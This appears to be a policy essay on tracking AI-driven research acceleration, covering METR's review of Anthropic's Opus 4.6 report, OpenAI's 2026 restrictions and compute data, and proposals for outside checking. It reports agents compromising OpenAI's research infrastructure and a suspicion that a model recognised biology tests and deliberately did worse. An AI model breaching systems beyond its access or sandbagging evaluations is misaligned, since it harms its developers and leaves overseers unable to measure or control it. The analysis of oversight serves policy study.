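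A small survey can't rule much out. Suppose 15 employees answer and all of them say that a model can't replace a researcher. Even if they were a random sample, up to about 18% of the staff could disagree, at the usual 95% confidence level. The survey would also miss the best evidence of what the model can do if it left out the few people who use the model most skilfully.

A yes-or-no question about replacement can also miss large gains in productivity. Suppose one model makes a team twice as productive and its successor makes the team four times as productive, but both still need a person to choose the experiments. Everyone could truthfully answer "no" for both models, even though the team's output doubled from the first to the second. A question with more answer options would show the change.

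METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. People may remain essential to the research while AI does most of the other work. In the simple model of the feedback loop, progress can even sustain its own acceleration while people still make the most important decisions. A company that watches only for full automation could therefore conclude that nothing serious has happened when its research is already much faster.

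METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 if it had relied only on the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating research in any important field. This kind of evidence becomes available only after release, so it can't help a company decide whether to release a model or start using it for research.

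thezvi had reached a similar view in February. In thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, he agreed with the release but argued that Anthropic's process was breaking down and wasn't on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and more detailed answer options. It also wanted Anthropic to report evidence that would give earlier warning of AI progress. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the two had discussed, which suggests that an outside reviewer can improve a company's argument even without the power to overrule the company. However, a better argument for the same conclusion wouldn't have changed what Anthropic did with the model.

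### What a restriction did at OpenAI

OpenAI restricted its own research in the summer of 2026 because of the attack on Hugging Face and the possible Critical cyber rating, rather than a self-improvement threshold. The data it has published still show how this kind of restriction affects a laboratory's use of computing power.

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to run agents during training. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions. Computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams changed how they worked. During this period, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. Until 6 August, it used most of the chips still running Astra-class experiments to test security and safety improvements.

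On 7 August, OpenAI required Astra to run in higher-security research environments. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class training fell by a further 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

OpenAI doesn't give chip counts, but these percentages imply that for every 100 chips used for Astra-class work before the restriction, about 293 were used for other models.

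| Chips for | Before 7 August | The following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

The total fell by only about 2%. Astra's share of the work fell from roughly a quarter to a tenth, but the chips stayed in use. OpenAI says this is consistent with researchers moving some of their training and experiments to other models, and its staff also said they found other uses for the chips.

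Restricting one model can slow its development much more than it slows the laboratory's research as a whole. Researchers could test a new training method on a smaller model and apply it to Astra later. Some work can't be done on a smaller model, because certain problems appear only in the largest ones. How much progress OpenAI lost depends on how much of the work was of this kind, which chip counts don't measure.

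The data cover one week and only part of OpenAI's training. The 59.2% fall also started from an unusual level, since the July restrictions had already reduced Astra-class work and turned much of it towards safety tests. Even so, total computing power for reinforcement learning fell under the July restrictions, which applied to a service that many teams needed, but hardly changed under the August restriction, which applied to one class of model.

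A rule meant to interrupt the feedback loop would therefore have to cover more than the training of the newest model. It could limit total experiment compute, or limit the use of new models as researchers, as Anthropic's 14-day wait does. If only new models were restricted, a company could still use its older ones, so the effect would depend on how much better the new model was.

Safety measures can also slow research by using computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If that reduced the chips available for experiments by a fifth, research would slow by about 10% in Greenblatt's model. That slowdown matters, but it is small compared with a doubling in the pace of progress.

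### Proposals for outside checking

OpenAI thinks the law should require it and other companies to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly. Its September report is a voluntary first attempt, and Fortune (2026) said it gives unusually granular detail about automation inside a leading company. Mandatory reporting would prevent a company from stopping its reports when its numbers became alarming.

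A reporting requirement would have to specify which numbers companies report, because if they could choose, they might report whatever made them look impressive to investors or harmless to regulators. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the easiest numbers to gather, such as the amount of code, are hard to interpret because nobody knows how they relate to research progress.

Cunningham and colleagues' calibration suggests that outsiders would need to know the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, the growth in research staff and experiment compute, and above all how much extra research each new model makes possible. The economists' proposed trials and questions for research managers could provide that last figure, but none of the measures in OpenAI's September report does.

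Critics can object that such numbers would help competitors, much as Anthropic argued in defence of its redactions. OpenAI says it has to balance transparency with protecting security and proprietary information. A single company-wide figure would reveal little about methods, but publishing it could still intensify the race if a rival concluded that it was falling behind.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside staff with employee-like access who could examine sensitive data without publishing it. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were an early version of this arrangement and showed its limits. thezvi quotes METR as saying that Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information it considered too sensitive, and that the interviews excluded certain topics. METR also could not overrule Anthropic's redactions.

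An evaluator with legal powers could insist on more information. One practical objection is that few people outside the companies understand frontier training well enough to interpret the data. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times, even with frequent help from Anthropic's specialists. A government team with less expertise might demand a lot of information and learn little from it.

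Outside testing can find things that a company's own tests miss. OpenAI's biology tests showed very little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the outside group Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some tests and did worse on them. If he is right, evaluators of research ability would need evidence from the model's everyday work as well as from tests.

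Reporting and inspection don't determine what a company must do once a model crosses a threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, describes an OpenAI proposal that would require developers to show they had adequate safeguards at each successive threshold before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't specify where the threshold would be or how a company would pass.

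OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold. Every company could calculate it on the same text, which is an advantage. But much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at research without making it much better at predicting text. A threshold based mainly on perplexity could therefore miss the abilities that matter most for the feedback loop.

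The argument for shared rules is that a company that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company might release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. If several companies followed such a policy, the least cautious one could set the standard for all of them. Shared rules would prevent this only if they also covered developers that didn't want to join, and if someone could check that companies were complying.
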